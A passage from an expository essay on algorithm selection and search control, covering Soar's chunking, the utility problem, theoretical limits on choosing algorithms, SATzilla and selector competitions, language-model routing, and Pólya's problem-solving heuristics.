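Other defaults apply when Soar can't make progress. If Soar has selected an operator that doesn't work in the current state, it looks for a state where the operator does work. If it has no candidates at all, it rejects the choice one level up and tries another path. If this happens at the top level, where there is nothing left to reject, Soar stops.

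Programmers can easily override these default rules with better knowledge. The rules propose the selection space but mark it as worst, so Soar prefers anything else a programmer suggests. In the current version, a program can also track how long it has spent in a substate and settle for a poor or even random choice when time is short.

A random choice is tolerable in the eight-puzzle because only 181,440 arrangements are reachable from any starting position, so even an unfocused search eventually finds the goal. Choosing at random would take far too long in a search through research directions that each take a year.

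### Turning an answer into a rule

When a substate produces a result, Soar can store it as a new rule, a process called chunking, so that it won't reach the same impasse again in a similar situation. Soar traces the result back through the rules that produced it to find which facts from the level above they depended on. Those facts become the new rule's conditions, and the result becomes its action.

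In the puzzle above, evaluating the first move produces a rule that gives 1 point to any move that slides a tile into its correct place. The rule doesn't mention the number 6, because the evaluation didn't depend on it, so it works just as well for the 3 or the 8. Settling the tie produces further rules that give preference to the better move without an evaluation.

Chunking, like distillation, uses slow reasoning to produce a fast substitute, but Soar can create a rule from a single substate. The rule also inherits any faults in that reasoning. If the measure in the eight-puzzle rates the 8 and the 1 as equally good, the rules that Soar learns from it will too.

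Laird and colleagues measured the effect on a different eight-puzzle position. Without learning, Soar examined 20 states to solve it. With chunking on, it examined 15, because rules learned from the first few moves helped with later ones. When it solved the same puzzle again, it examined 10. When Soar instead learned from a puzzle with different starting and final positions, it examined 16 states on the original puzzle, which was four fewer than without learning, compared with ten fewer after practice on the same puzzle.

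How well the rules transfer depends on how the programmer describes the board. In another version of the puzzle, Soar learned to put the tiles in place one at a time, using 35 fixed sequences of moves. When the board was described as a grid of numbers, Soar needed 112 rules to cover all the sequences. It needed only 61 when the description recorded which squares were next to each other and where each tile belonged, because a sequence learned in one corner also worked in another after a rotation.

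### Two rules that saved 25 minutes

The eight-puzzle is a toy, but Laird and colleagues also tried Soar on a commercial problem. R1 was a program with about 3,300 rules that Digital Equipment Corporation used to work out how to assemble the parts of a computer order. The researchers rebuilt about 16% of it in Soar and called the result R1-Soar. They began with rules for what it could do and what counted as a finished computer, but no control knowledge about this task. Then they added control rules by hand, with these results on one small order:

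| Control rules written by people | Decisions without learning | Decisions while learning | Decisions on repeating the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,731 | 485 | 7 |
| 2 | 243 | 111 | 7 |
| 10 | 150 | 90 | 7 |

Adding two control rules to the system's existing 232 cut the time from 29 minutes to four, at about one decision per second. Ten control rules were enough to match the control knowledge in the corresponding part of R1.

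This is good evidence that choosing the next step can take much less knowledge than carrying it out. It also fits the view that a worker who chooses badly may lack only a few pieces of knowledge. But the rules came from R1, so people had already worked out how to do the job, and the result doesn't show how hard it would have been to find those pieces in a new field.

Through chunking, Soar learned control rules to replace the ones people had written. It started with none for the task and learned 59, more than people had needed because each learned rule covered a narrower range of situations. The drop to 7 decisions is less impressive than it looks because Soar was repeating an order it had just completed.

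A larger version of R1-Soar was a better test of whether learned rules helped with new orders. It covered about 25% of R1 and started with 27 control rules that people had written for the task. Laird and colleagues ran it on 15 typical orders, letting it keep the rules it learned from one order to the next. The number of decisions fell by 14% on average, mostly because of rules that Soar learned and used within the same order. Rules from earlier orders sometimes helped, but some were too general and misdirected the search.

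When the researchers ran the same 15 orders again, the saving rose to 49%, and after another round of learning it reached 84%. These later gains came from stored results for orders that Soar had already processed. Transfer was poor partly because the programmers had written many rules that tested for a particular number, where a comparison between two numbers would have applied more widely.

### When more advice makes the system slower

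These results are counts of decisions, but each decision takes longer when there are more rules to check. Suppose a control rule saves two seconds whenever it applies, but it applies at only one decision in 100, and checking it takes 0.03 seconds at every decision. Over 100 decisions, the rule saves two seconds but takes three seconds to check, so the system would be faster without it. AI researchers call this the utility problem.

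The worker who spends most of an hour reading the log of earlier attempts has a similar problem.

Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, argued that control knowledge is effective only if its total benefit outweighs the total time spent checking whether it applies. Their problem-solving system, PRODIGY, learned control rules by explaining its own successes and failures, and it was selective about what it learned. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning the Utility of Explanation-Based Learning*, warned that rules learned this way may not be useful in practice. PRODIGY therefore estimated how much time each rule saved, how often it applied and how long it took to check.

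Even with this safeguard, the method doesn't suit every task. *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* attributes the method's success to explanations that don't have to repeat the same step. When a robot has to free the bottom block of a tower, for example, the explanation must deal with each block above it. A rule learned from a tower of three may therefore not help with a tower of four, and the system could end up with a separate rule for every height. The paper also predicts that a program could sometimes get equally good control rules by analysing the task description, without solving any practice problems.

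Soar had a particularly bad form of the problem, which its developers called "expensive chunks". A single learned rule could take a very long time to check because its conditions matched in so many combinations. Suppose a rule's conditions describe a route along five roads, and every town has four roads leading out of it. There are four ways to match the first road, 16 to match the first two, and 1,024 to match all five. For ten roads, there are more than a million. Soar might have to work through these combinations even when none of them leads anywhere useful.

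Rosenbloom and colleagues reported a remedy that guaranteed the time needed to check a rule would grow no faster than its number of conditions. One way to guarantee this is to let each condition match only one item. Checking a ten-road route then takes about ten steps, but a rule can no longer consider all the roads out of a town at once, so the system may need more rules to cover the same ground. That would add to a second problem, which is that a very large number of rules takes a long time to check even if each one is quick. Rosenbloom and colleagues hoped to deal with this by checking rules in parallel on several processors. At the time, Soar made about ten decisions per second, and searching its memory for matching rules was the main limit on its speed.

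The developers have since rebuilt chunking to make the rules as general as possible without covering cases where they would be wrong. Laird reported in 2022 that creating rules this way takes little time and saves much more.

### What people still had to provide

Soar could evaluate its moves in the eight-puzzle because someone had programmed it with criteria for progress. An experiment with school arithmetic shows how Soar behaves when it has no criteria for distinguishing good results from bad ones.

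Rosenbloom and colleagues gave Soar nine operators for subtracting numbers in columns, such as borrowing from the next column, writing down a difference and moving left. Soar had to learn when to use each one. Its test for success checked only that every column had an answer, so wrong answers passed too. Looking ahead would therefore have taught it to prefer whatever filled in the columns soonest. To prevent this, the researchers advised Soar on which operators to evaluate first, so that the first answer it found was correct.

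With that help, Soar learned very general rules, such as borrowing when the bottom digit in a column is larger than the top one. One or two rules for each operator were enough to solve every subtraction problem with a positive answer. Soar could have checked its answers by adding, but somebody would have had to provide or teach that procedure too. A group of workers with no outside check on its answers has the same difficulty.

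Correcting a bad strategy also depends on finding out that it failed. Once Soar has detected a mistake, it can work out what it should have done and learn another rule that produces the right choice in future, but it does not delete the wrong rule.

People also supplied the operators in all of these experiments. In 1987, Laird and colleagues wrote that Soar still lacked several abilities, including deliberate planning, taking on new tasks automatically and creating new ways to represent a problem. When no rule proposes an operator, the current version can try to construct one in a substate, using facts and past experiences from its memory or advice from a person. Chunking can then turn the result into a rule that proposes the operator next time.

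This kind of impasse is the most relevant to open-ended search. Lookahead and preferences can help break a tie between approaches, but a mathematician who has no idea how to begin a proof must first think of an approach.

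## Choosing an algorithm versus solving the problem: what can be proved

Anyone with several approaches to a problem has to pick one. Computer scientists have studied this choice for algorithms, which are procedures precise enough for a computer to follow. Algorithm selection means choosing which of several algorithms to run on each instance of a problem, such as one particular list of numbers to sort. Choosing has been proved to be as hard as solving the problem in some cases and to take little computation in others.

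### Rice's model

The standard model comes from John Rice's *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (1975), a Purdue University report that he published as an article in 1976. It has four parts:

- The problem space contains every instance that might come up.
- The feature space contains measurements of an instance, such as the length of a list.
- The algorithm space is the menu of algorithms.
- The performance space records how well each algorithm does on each instance, for example how long it takes.

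The task is to find a selection mapping, a rule that uses an instance's features to select an algorithm, ideally the best one for every instance. According to *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems* (2012), a survey of the field, Rice also considered more modest aims, such as finding the best rule for a limited class of problems, and asked whether a best rule exists.

Suppose each instance is a list of 1,000 numbers, and performance is the number of comparisons needed to sort it. Insertion sort moves each number back until it is in place. It takes about 1,100 comparisons on a sorted list with 100 separate pairs of neighbours swapped, but about 250,000 on a shuffled list. Merge sort, which sorts small groups and then combines them, takes about 5,000 on the nearly sorted list and never more than 9,000 on any list. One possible feature is the number of neighbouring pairs in the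 wrong order, which takes 999 comparisons to count. A rule could choose insertion sort when the count is below 150 and merge sort otherwise. It would sort the nearly sorted list in about 2,100 comparisons, including the count.

The rule of choosing insertion sort when few neighbours are in the wrong order fails badly on a list that runs from 501 to 1,000 and then from 1 to 500. Only one pair of neighbours is in the wrong order, so the rule chooses insertion sort, which takes about 250,000 comparisons. A better feature would prevent this, but might take longer to measure. Gupta and Roughgarden (2015) note in a footnote to *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection* that computing the features has to be easier than solving the instance. A worker who answers a strategy question from a page of notes is in the same position, because the notes serve as the features.

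### When choosing is as hard as solving

For any yes-or-no problem, such as whether a number is prime, choosing between two algorithms can be exactly as hard as solving the problem. Suppose one algorithm prints "yes" whatever the input is, and the other prints "no". Both finish instantly, and exactly one of them is right on any given instance, so a rule that always picks the right one solves the problem.

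Nobody would use these two algorithms in practice, but mathematicians face a similar choice when they decide whether to try to prove a conjecture or look for a counterexample. Someone who always chose correctly would know which conjectures were true.

Questions about the next step of a search can be just as hard. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. Here is a formula with three variables:

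(A or B) and (A or not C) and (not B or C) and (B or C)

At least one part of every bracket has to hold. Suppose someone can always give a correct answer to the question "Is there a solution with this variable false?" Three answers are then enough to find a solution:

1. Is there a solution with A false? The first bracket would need B to be true, the third would then need C to be true, and the second would fail. The answer is no, so A must be true.
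2. With A true, is there a solution with B false? Yes, so make B false.
3. With A true and B false, is there a solution with C false? The last bracket would fail, so the answer is no and C must be true.

A formula with 300 variables takes 300 answers, although the variables have about 2 × 10^90 possible combinations of values. If the formula has no solution, the procedure ends with a combination that fails a quick check.

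Each of these is a strategy question because it asks whether a branch of the search is worth entering. Anyone who could answer them quickly and without error could also solve SAT quickly. This argument does not apply to the value estimates Saunders proposed, because they are allowed to be wrong.

A strategy question can even be harder than the problem itself. For example, adding "or D" to every bracket of a difficult formula, where D is a new variable, makes the formula trivial to solve, because setting D to true satisfies every bracket. But finding out whether the new formula has a solution with D false requires solving the original formula.

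### How hard SAT is

Nobody has proved that SAT is hard. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. SAT belongs to NP, and a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would give one for every problem in NP. In the 2026 blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* on Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch gives this as one reason to believe that P and NP differ. Another is that many people have looked for such an algorithm and failed. He says neither is a proof, and the question remains open.

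Many researchers used to rely on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, in which each bracket has three parts, and states that every algorithm for n variables needs time 2^(cn), for some fixed c greater than zero. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. OpenAI's algorithm takes time of roughly

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

so the exponent grows a little more slowly than n. The refutation also disposes of the hypothesis's strong form, which made a similar claim about formulas with longer brackets. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both companies produced proofs in Lean. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary proof of 18 pages, which Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*,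 describes.

None of this helps with formulas of a realistic size. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination for any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and brackets, a number with 39,457 digits. The algorithm also doesn't settle P versus NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it gives nothing new for some other problems in NP, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

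The argument about the three questions also holds, because it compares two tasks without assuming how long either takes. But the refutation weakens the case that a problem is hard because nobody has found a fast method for it. Gasarch lists two other widely held assumptions of this kind that were refuted at about the same time. One was that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes time that grows essentially as n². Anthropic obtained an algorithm whose running time grows as n^1.9992.

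### When no rule can always choose correctly

If the algorithms to choose from can include any program, no selection rule can always be right. The survey of algorithm selection credits Guo with proving this in 2003, and a simple example shows why. Suppose one program gives an adequate answer at once, while another runs some program Q first and gives a perfect answer only if Q stops. The second program is better exactly when Q stops, so we could use a rule that always picked the better one to determine whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

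Rice's theorem, named after a different Rice, extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs do. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of a program that is supposed to add 1 to any number. No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it does this.

A deadline makes the choice possible again, because someone with ten minutes can run the second program for ten minutes and see whether it finishes. But choosing this way takes as long as running the program to solve the problem.

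### Trying everything in turn

Trying the algorithms may still be the most efficient way to choose one. Suppose four algorithms would take 3, 40, 90 and 500 minutes, and a fifth would never finish. Running all five in rotation, a minute at a time, produces a solution within 15 minutes, even if nobody knows anything about them. In general, running k algorithms in turn takes at most about k times as long as running the best one alone. Perfect advice about which of five algorithms to run can therefore save at most about four-fifths of the work.

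This requires some way to recognise a solution. Running "always yes" and "always no" in turn takes no time, but it gives both answers and no way to tell which is right. The workers in the bathtub example had the same problem with their four estimates. The algorithms must also be easy to pause and resume, and k times the running time can still be too much when each attempt takes a year.

In 1973 Leonid Levin extended the idea to a menu of all possible programs. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have an equal share of the computer's time. His universal search halves a program's share for every extra bit in its length. If the best program is l bits long, takes time T, and produces an answer that takes time V to check, the search takes about

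2^l × (T + V)

*Searching for Bobby Fisher*, a blog post about the method, gives this bound. The factor 2^l doesn't depend on the size of the instance, so if P equals NP, Levin's procedure already solves every satisfiable SAT formula in polynomial time, without anyone having to discover a better algorithm first.

In practice the factor is enormous. Suppose the best program takes one second, including the time to check its answer:

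| Menu | Approximate time when trying everything |
|---|---|
| 5 algorithms | 5 seconds |
| 1,000 algorithms | 17 minutes |
| All programs, if the best is 20 bits long | 12 days |
| All programs, if the best is 50 bits long | 36 million years |

Fifty bits is about six characters of text.

Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, studied whether the factor could grow as a power of the program's length instead of exponentially. For universal search this is impossible unless P equals NP, because the search covers programs that only print a fixed answer, and choosing the right one of those means finding the answer. If a formula with 300 variables has a solution, some program not much longer than 300 bits prints it immediately. A search with the smaller factor would reach that program quickly, and so would solve SAT quickly.

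When someone can check the answer, more of the difficulty is in choosing an approach if there are more options. A strategy question can help a group choose among five approaches, but the group can manage without it. If the options include every possible program, almost all of the difficulty is in choosing one.

A series of choices among a few options can also produce a very large number of possibilities. A ten-step proof with ten possible moves at each step has ten billion possible sequences. If a check after each step can reject every wrong move, 100 attempts are enough to find the proof. If the only check comes at the end, finding it could take all ten billion.

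Experience can effectively shrink the menu. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a version of universal search that reuses solutions to earlier problems. In experiments, it found a way to change its own priorities that sped up the search 1,000 times, about as much as shortening the right program by ten bits would. Knowing Pell's equation helps a mathematician in a similar way, because "rearrange this into Pell's equation" is a short instruction only for someone who already knows the equation.

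### Learning to choose from past instances

Gupta and Roughgarden analyse a simple way to use experience. Someone collects m past instances, runs every algorithm on all of them, and picks the one with the lowest average cost. If past and future instances come independently from the same source, this method is reliable when

m ≥ c (H/ε)² (d + ln(1/δ))

The terms are as follows:

- H is the highest possible cost of running an algorithm on one instance.
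- ε is the largest acceptable error in any algorithm's measured average. The chosen algorithm's true average is then within 2ε of the best on the menu.
- δ is the acceptable probability that this guarantee fails.
- d is the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how varied the menu is.
- c is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem.

(The "PAC" in the paper's title stands for "probably approximately correct", where δ covers "probably" and ε covers "approximately".)

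Given a performance threshold for each of several instances, each algorithm produces a pattern of thresholds met and missed. The pseudo-dimension, d, is the largest number of instances for which some set of thresholds makes every possible pattern occur. There are 2^d patterns for d instances, and k algorithms can produce at most k of them, so d is at most log₂ k. That means d is at most 2 for a menu of five algorithms and 19 for a menu of a million.

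Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, shows how many past instances are enough to choose from a finite menu of algorithms. If no run takes more than 60 minutes, about 1,060 instances are enough to choose among five algorithms and have a 95% probability of getting one whose average time is within six minutes of the best. For a million algorithms, about 3,500 are enough. Halving the acceptable error multiplies these figures by four. The number of instances therefore grows slowly with the size of the menu, but if every algorithm has to be run on every instance, the number of test runs rises from 5,300 to 3.5 billion.

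Some infinite menus behave like small ones. In the knapsack problem, someone has to pack the most valuable set of items into a bag of limited size. A greedy method gives each item a score and packs the items from the highest score down, skipping any that don't fit. One family of methods uses the score

value / size^ρ

where ρ can be any number from 0 upwards. With ρ = 0 the method ranks items by value, and with ρ = 1 it ranks them by value per unit of size.

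Suppose the bag holds 10 units. One instance has three items, with values 10, 6 and 5 and sizes 10, 5 and 5 respectively. With ρ = 0 the method packs only the item of value 10, and with ρ = 1 it packs the other two, for a total of 11. Another instance has an item of value 10 and size 10 and an item of value 2 and size 1. With ρ = 0 the total is again 10, but with ρ = 1 the method packs the small item first, which leaves no room for the large one, and the total is only 2. Which setting is better on average depends on which instances are common.

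Two items of different sizes have equal scores for at most one value of ρ. With 100 items there are 4,950 pairs, so although ρ can take infinitely many values, the packing order changes at most 4,950 times as ρ increases. Every value of ρ between two consecutive changes gives the same result. Gupta and Roughgarden prove that the pseudo-dimension of such a family of algorithms grows only with the logarithm of the number of items.

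They connect this to a US auction of broadcasting licences in 2016, which the government expected to raise more than $20 billion. The auction's greedy rule had to weigh each station's value against the number of other stations it interfered with. The designers chose the weighting by trial and error on artificial examples, and the theorem gives some justification for doing so.

The guarantee is only relative to the other algorithms on the menu, which may all be bad. It also assumes that somebody knows how each algorithm would have performed on the past instances. To choose among five research directions with the error limits above, a group would need about 1,060 past cases in which people had followed all five to the end.

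### What "no free lunch" implies

Past instances help only if future ones resemble them. Without assuming any such resemblance, David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all search methods that never check the same place twice perform equally well on average over every possible problem, if each problem counts equally. This result is called the no-free-lunch theorem.

An example with three boxes shows why. Each box either holds a coin or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. A searcher finds the first coin in the first box opened in four arrangements, in the second in two, and in the third in one. The remaining arrangement has no coins. These counts are the same for any order of opening, even if the searcher changes the order after opening an empty box.

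So no strategy for choosing what to try next can be better than the others on every kind of problem. A group that knows nothing about a problem has no reason to expect one order of search to work better than another. But the theorem doesn't imply that all methods are equally good in practice. If the left box has a coin in it nine times out of ten, it makes sense to open that one first.

The theorem also averages over all possible problems, and the ones people work on are a tiny and unusual fraction of these. There are 2^1,048,576 possible yes-or-no tests for strings of twenty 0s and 1s, but fewer than 2^1,001 of them have a description of 1,000 bits or less. Almost all the rest have no pattern that a searcher could use. The theorem doesn't count the time spent deciding where to look, so it can't settle whether choosing an algorithm takes less work than solving the problem. The parity rule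 in Saunders's string search gives no advantage when averaged over all possible tests, but it helps on problems where it usually holds.

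## Choosing an algorithm versus solving the problem: what has been measured

Formulas from practical work, such as checking that a chip works as designed, have patterns that most possible formulas lack, so past results can help predict new ones. Researchers have used these patterns to build selectors, programs that choose an algorithm for each new instance. Much of the early work was on the satisfiability problem (SAT).

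### How SATzilla chooses a solver

SATzilla chooses among existing SAT solvers. To build the 2007 version, Xu, Hutter and colleagues (*SATzilla*, 2011) ran seven solvers on each of 4,811 formulas from earlier competitions, for up to 20 minutes per run. They then fitted a model for each solver that predicts its running time from 48 features of the formula. Some features are simple counts, such as the number of variables, and others record how far a solver gets in a second.

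The version for mixed types of formula handles a new one as follows:

1. It runs one solver for five seconds and another for two. These presolvers deal with easy formulas before SATzilla spends any time on choosing. The first one alone solved 43% of the mixed collection.
2. It computes the features, which takes about seven seconds on average.
3. If the features aren't ready after 60 seconds, it stops computing them and runs a fallback solver, the one that did best on such formulas in training.
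4. Otherwise it predicts each solver's running time and runs the one with the shortest. If that solver crashes, it runs the next best.

Having more solvers to choose from doesn't always help, because each extra one is another chance to choose badly. The version for random formulas used only three of the seven solvers.

SATzilla won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition, where more than 30 solvers competed. In Xu and colleagues' own tests on mixed formulas, it took 159 seconds on average, while the best of its individual solvers took 389. Computing the features it uses to choose a solver took only about 4% of SATzilla's time. This is good evidence that choosing a method can take far less work than using it, once the training is done. However, the averages in the paper imply that the solver runs needed for training took about 290 days of computer time. SATzilla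 saved 230 seconds per formula, so it would have to solve about 110,000 formulas to save as much time as those runs took.

A model using the same features also predicted whether a formula had a solution. It was right for 94% of random formulas, 92% of industrial ones and 70% of hand-made ones. SATzilla uses this prediction of the answer itself to improve its estimates of solving time.

Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff (2018), in *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017*, credit SATzilla with several more first places in 2009 and 2012. From 2013, the SAT competitions excluded solvers that combined more than two others. Bischl, Kerschke and colleagues explain in *ASlib* (2015) that the selectors' victories had made it harder for new solvers to get attention.

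### Measuring the possible gain

Researchers compare a selector with two baselines, because beating one solver doesn't show how much better the selector could have done. The single best solver is the algorithm with the best average result on the training instances. The virtual best solver is an imaginary selector that picks the best algorithm for each instance and takes no time to do so. At the 2014 SAT Competition, the best of 35 solvers solved 77% of the industrial formulas in one track, and picking the best of the 35 for each formula would have solved 92%.

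The usual score is the share of this gap that the selector closes:

(single best − selector) / (single best − virtual best)

Suppose the single best solver takes 1,000 seconds on average, the virtual best solver takes 200, and a selector takes 400, including the time to compute features. The selector closes (1,000 − 400) / (1,000 − 200) = 75% of the gap. A selector that took 1,200 seconds would score −25%, and always running the single best solver would be faster.

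Most of these tests count a failed run as ten times the time limit. With a limit of 1,200 seconds, a selector that solves 99 formulas in ten seconds each and fails on one averages about 130 seconds, of which the failure contributes 120. A good score therefore depends much more on avoiding solvers that fail than on finding the fastest one.

### Results in other fields

ASlib is a public library of test collections for selectors. Bischl and colleagues describe 17 collections from six fields, including one on rearranging stacks of containers in a port. Each collection records how every algorithm did on every instance, so a researcher can test a selector by looking up the results. *Frugal Algorithm Selection* (2024) counts 44 collections and notes that several took more than 100 days of computer time to produce, and some took up to three years.

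Two public challenges used this format, with eight entries each. The best selectors closed about two-thirds of the gap on average in 2015 and 62% in 2017, when the collections were more varied. The averages hide large differences:

| Collection | Year | Gap closed by the median entry | Gap closed by the best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random SAT formulas (2011 set) | 2015 | 92% | 96% |
| Container stacking | 2015 | 65% | 71% |
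| Industrial SAT formulas (2011 set) | 2015 | 0% | 13% |
| Random SAT formulas (2012 set) | 2015 | 0% | 23% |
| Mixed integer programming | 2017 | 44% | 51% |
| Machine-learning methods | 2017 | 0% | 22% |
| Constraint problems, scored on solution quality | 2017 | −59% | 98% |

The two lowest-ranked entries in 2017 averaged −110% and −151%, so always using one solver would have been much better.

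Lindauer and colleagues point out that choosing a selector is also a selection problem. A perfect choice among the 2017 entries would have closed 71% of the gap, compared with 62% for the winner. The extra level of choice could therefore add at most nine percentage points, which supports the view that the benefit of adding levels of planning soon shrinks.

### Why selectors fail

Features can take too long to compute. For industrial SAT formulas, some features take more than half of the total time allowed. SATzilla's 60-second limit cut off the computation for 19% of its industrial formulas. Its advantage over its best solver was smallest on industrial formulas, where it was 23% faster, compared with more than three times as fast on random ones.

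A small training set makes it easy to learn a rule that worked only by chance. The constraint collection in the last row of the table has 100 instances and 95 features. Five of the eight entries did worse there than the single best solver, though a bug affected two of the five. The 98% was also lucky, since fewer than one run in 200 did as well when Lindauer and colleagues reran the winning system with 1,500 different random seeds. With a typical result on this collection, the overall winner would have come third.

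The machine-learning collection was also small, with 105 data sets, and choosing the best method for each one was only about 2% better than always using the single best method overall. Lindauer and colleagues tested a simple selector on 100 random splits of the data, and it did worse than the single best method on 18 of them.

Chance can also inflate the target set by the virtual best solver. Most of the best solvers for the 2012 random formulas make random choices as they run, and the collection records one run of each. The virtual best solver's results therefore include lucky runs that no selector could have predicted.

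New instances may also differ from those the designers had in mind. Szeider (2026), in *Algorithm Selection with Zero Domain Knowledge via Text Embeddings*, cites a finding that SATzilla's original feature program failed on more than a fifth of modern competition formulas.

### Selection without expert features

Szeider's own selector, ZeroFolio, needs no hand-designed features. It shuffles the lines of the problem file, keeps the first 10,000 characters, and uses a general-purpose text model from Google to turn them into a list of numbers. It then finds the ten past instances with the most similar numbers and picks the algorithm that did best on them, giving more weight to the closest.

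This crude method closed between 18% and 89% of the gap on 11 collections. It beat a standard selector with expert-designed features on nine of them, and the standard selector did worse than the single best solver on two. ZeroFolio contains no theory of SAT or of any other problem. A worker who doesn't understand a problem may likewise be able to choose a method by finding similar cases, if somebody has recorded how every method did on them.

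Language models can do other parts of the expert's job. *Synthesizing Feature Extractors* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes a new feature program for each family of problems. *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) examines whether a language model's internal representation of an instance contains enough information to choose an algorithm.

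Other systems ask a language model to compare written descriptions of the problem and the candidate algorithms, according to *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025). The survey also covers systems in which the model writes algorithms, such as EoH, where it turns a rule of thumb described in words into code. Writing algorithms means the choice is no longer limited to a fixed set of candidates, and AI models have already found a new algorithm for 3-SAT. But a new algorithm has no past results, so somebody has to run it on many instances before a selector can learn when to use it.

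### Choosing between language models

Routing applies the same idea to language models by choosing which model should answer each query. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten routing methods, using 33 models and 21 data sets in total. The best router was up to 4% more accurate than the best single model, or matched its accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. Several routers failed to beat the best single model. A commercial router was 24.7% less accurate, though it chose from a different set of models.

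The routers did worst on queries that few models could answer, where the choice of model mattered most. In a pool of 20 small models, there were 410 queries that at most three models answered correctly. Two of the leading routers picked a correct model for about 24% of these. Picking at random would have succeeded at most 15% of the time, so the routers had learned only a little about which model to choose.

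*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routers on five benchmarks and found that the best ones performed almost equally well. Looking up similar past queries, much as ZeroFolio does, was among the top two methods on every benchmark. Even the best routers were 10 to 30 percentage points less accurate than a perfect choice. Training on 13 times as many queries, with larger and better-adapted text models, added only 1.24 points on average.

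Lu and colleagues suggest that the routers mostly learn which models are good in general, because they must predict success before seeing any attempt. They propose giving routers the beginning of each model's answer. SATzilla already does something similar when it runs a solver for a second to compute features. If Lu and colleagues are right, a worker may answer "Which approach looks promising?" much better after briefly trying each approach than after reading a description of the problem.

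Much of the gain may also come from simple rules. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 294 questions to 14 models twice and counted an answer only if it was right both times. The best single model missed 29 questions that some other model got right. A fixed table that assigned one model to each of seven types of task, such as coding or mathematics, recovered 21 of the 29 (72%). This is probably an overestimate, since Lee chose the table using the same questions. Each type of task also came from a single source, so the table may partly reflect differences between sources. Repeating the test with the same settings changed 5.4% of the individual results, which makes small gains from routing hard to trust.

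Luck also inflates the virtual best solver's score here. Suppose two models each have an independent 50% chance of answering a question correctly. At least one of them will be right 75% of the time, but a router that has to pick one can't do better than 50%. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026) criticises benchmarks that treat the higher figure as the router's target.

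In a follow-up, *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Chen (2026) tested three models on 500 competition mathematics problems, sampling 30 answers per problem from each. Always using the smallest model gave 96.1% accuracy. Picking the model with the highest success rate on each problem, which requires knowing those rates beforehand, would have given 97.4%. Choosing could add little because the smallest model already solved nearly every problem, so this result doesn't show how much choosing would matter on harder problems.

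### What open-ended search lacks

SATzilla chose among seven solvers, which could be compared by their running times on thousands of past formulas. Someone choosing a research direction may have no complete list of options, and past cases usually show only what happened to the direction people followed. Experts may also disagree about whether it succeeded. A strategy question about such a search could still have a useful answer, but the success of algorithm selectors like SATzilla is weak evidence that a worker with 15 minutes could find it.

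Another limit of the training data is that Xu and colleagues removed the formulas that none of the seven solvers could solve, about 32% of those they had collected. This was sensible, because such formulas give no reason to prefer one solver to another. But an unsolved research problem is like the removed formulas, since every method tried on it has failed.

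## Whether people can be taught to ask what to try next

Mathematicians were trying to teach people how to choose a method long before anyone built a selector like SATzilla. The best-known attempt is George Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945), which collects the questions that good problem solvers seem to ask themselves when they are stuck. Is there a related problem with a known solution? Would a simpler version help? Can I work backwards from the answer? Each question suggests something to try next. Pólya called such advice heuristic, meaning that it often helps but guarantees nothing.

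Mathematicians recognised their own habits in the book, but students got much less out of it. Alan Schoenfeld, a researcher in mathematics education, took up the subject in the 1970s after hearing that students who had lessons in Pólya's strategies did not learn to use them effectively. Schoenfeld's review *Learning to Think Mathematically* (1992) cites two early studies in which the heuristics students learned did not carry over to new areas. AI researchers had no more success. Allen Newell, who helped design Soar, summed up their attitude as "Polya revered and Polya ignored", because they admired the advice but found it too informal to build on.

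The complaint is that Pólya described the strategies of good problem solvers without the details a beginner would need to carry them out. Someone who already used a strategy could recognise it in his description.

### One piece of advice, three strategies

Pólya's advice to look at special cases is less simple than it sounds. Schoenfeld tries it on three problems, and each one needs a different kind of special case.

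The first problem asks for a formula for the sum 1/2! + 2/3! + 3/4! + ... + n/(n + 1)!, where 4! means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. It helps to try n = 1, 2, 3 and 4. The sums are 1/2, 5/6, 23/24 and 119/120, which suggests the formula 1 − 1/(n + 1)!. A proof by induction then confirms the formula by showing that it still holds each time n goes up by one.

The second is about what happens to the roots of a polynomial (the values of x that make it zero) when its coefficients are reversed. Working through polynomials of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on can waste a lot of time. The useful special cases are polynomials that factor easily. For example, x² − 5x + 6 is (x − 2)(x − 3), with roots 2 and 3. Its reverse, 6x² − 5x + 1, is (2x − 1)(3x − 1), with roots 1/2 and 1/3. Each root seems to become its reciprocal.

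In the third, a sequence starts with any two numbers, and every later term is the average of the two before it. The task is to find the number the sequence approaches. Starting with 0 and 1 gives 1/2, 3/4, 5/8, 11/16 and so on, which approaches 2/3. This suggests that the sequence always approaches the point two-thirds of the way from the first number to the second.

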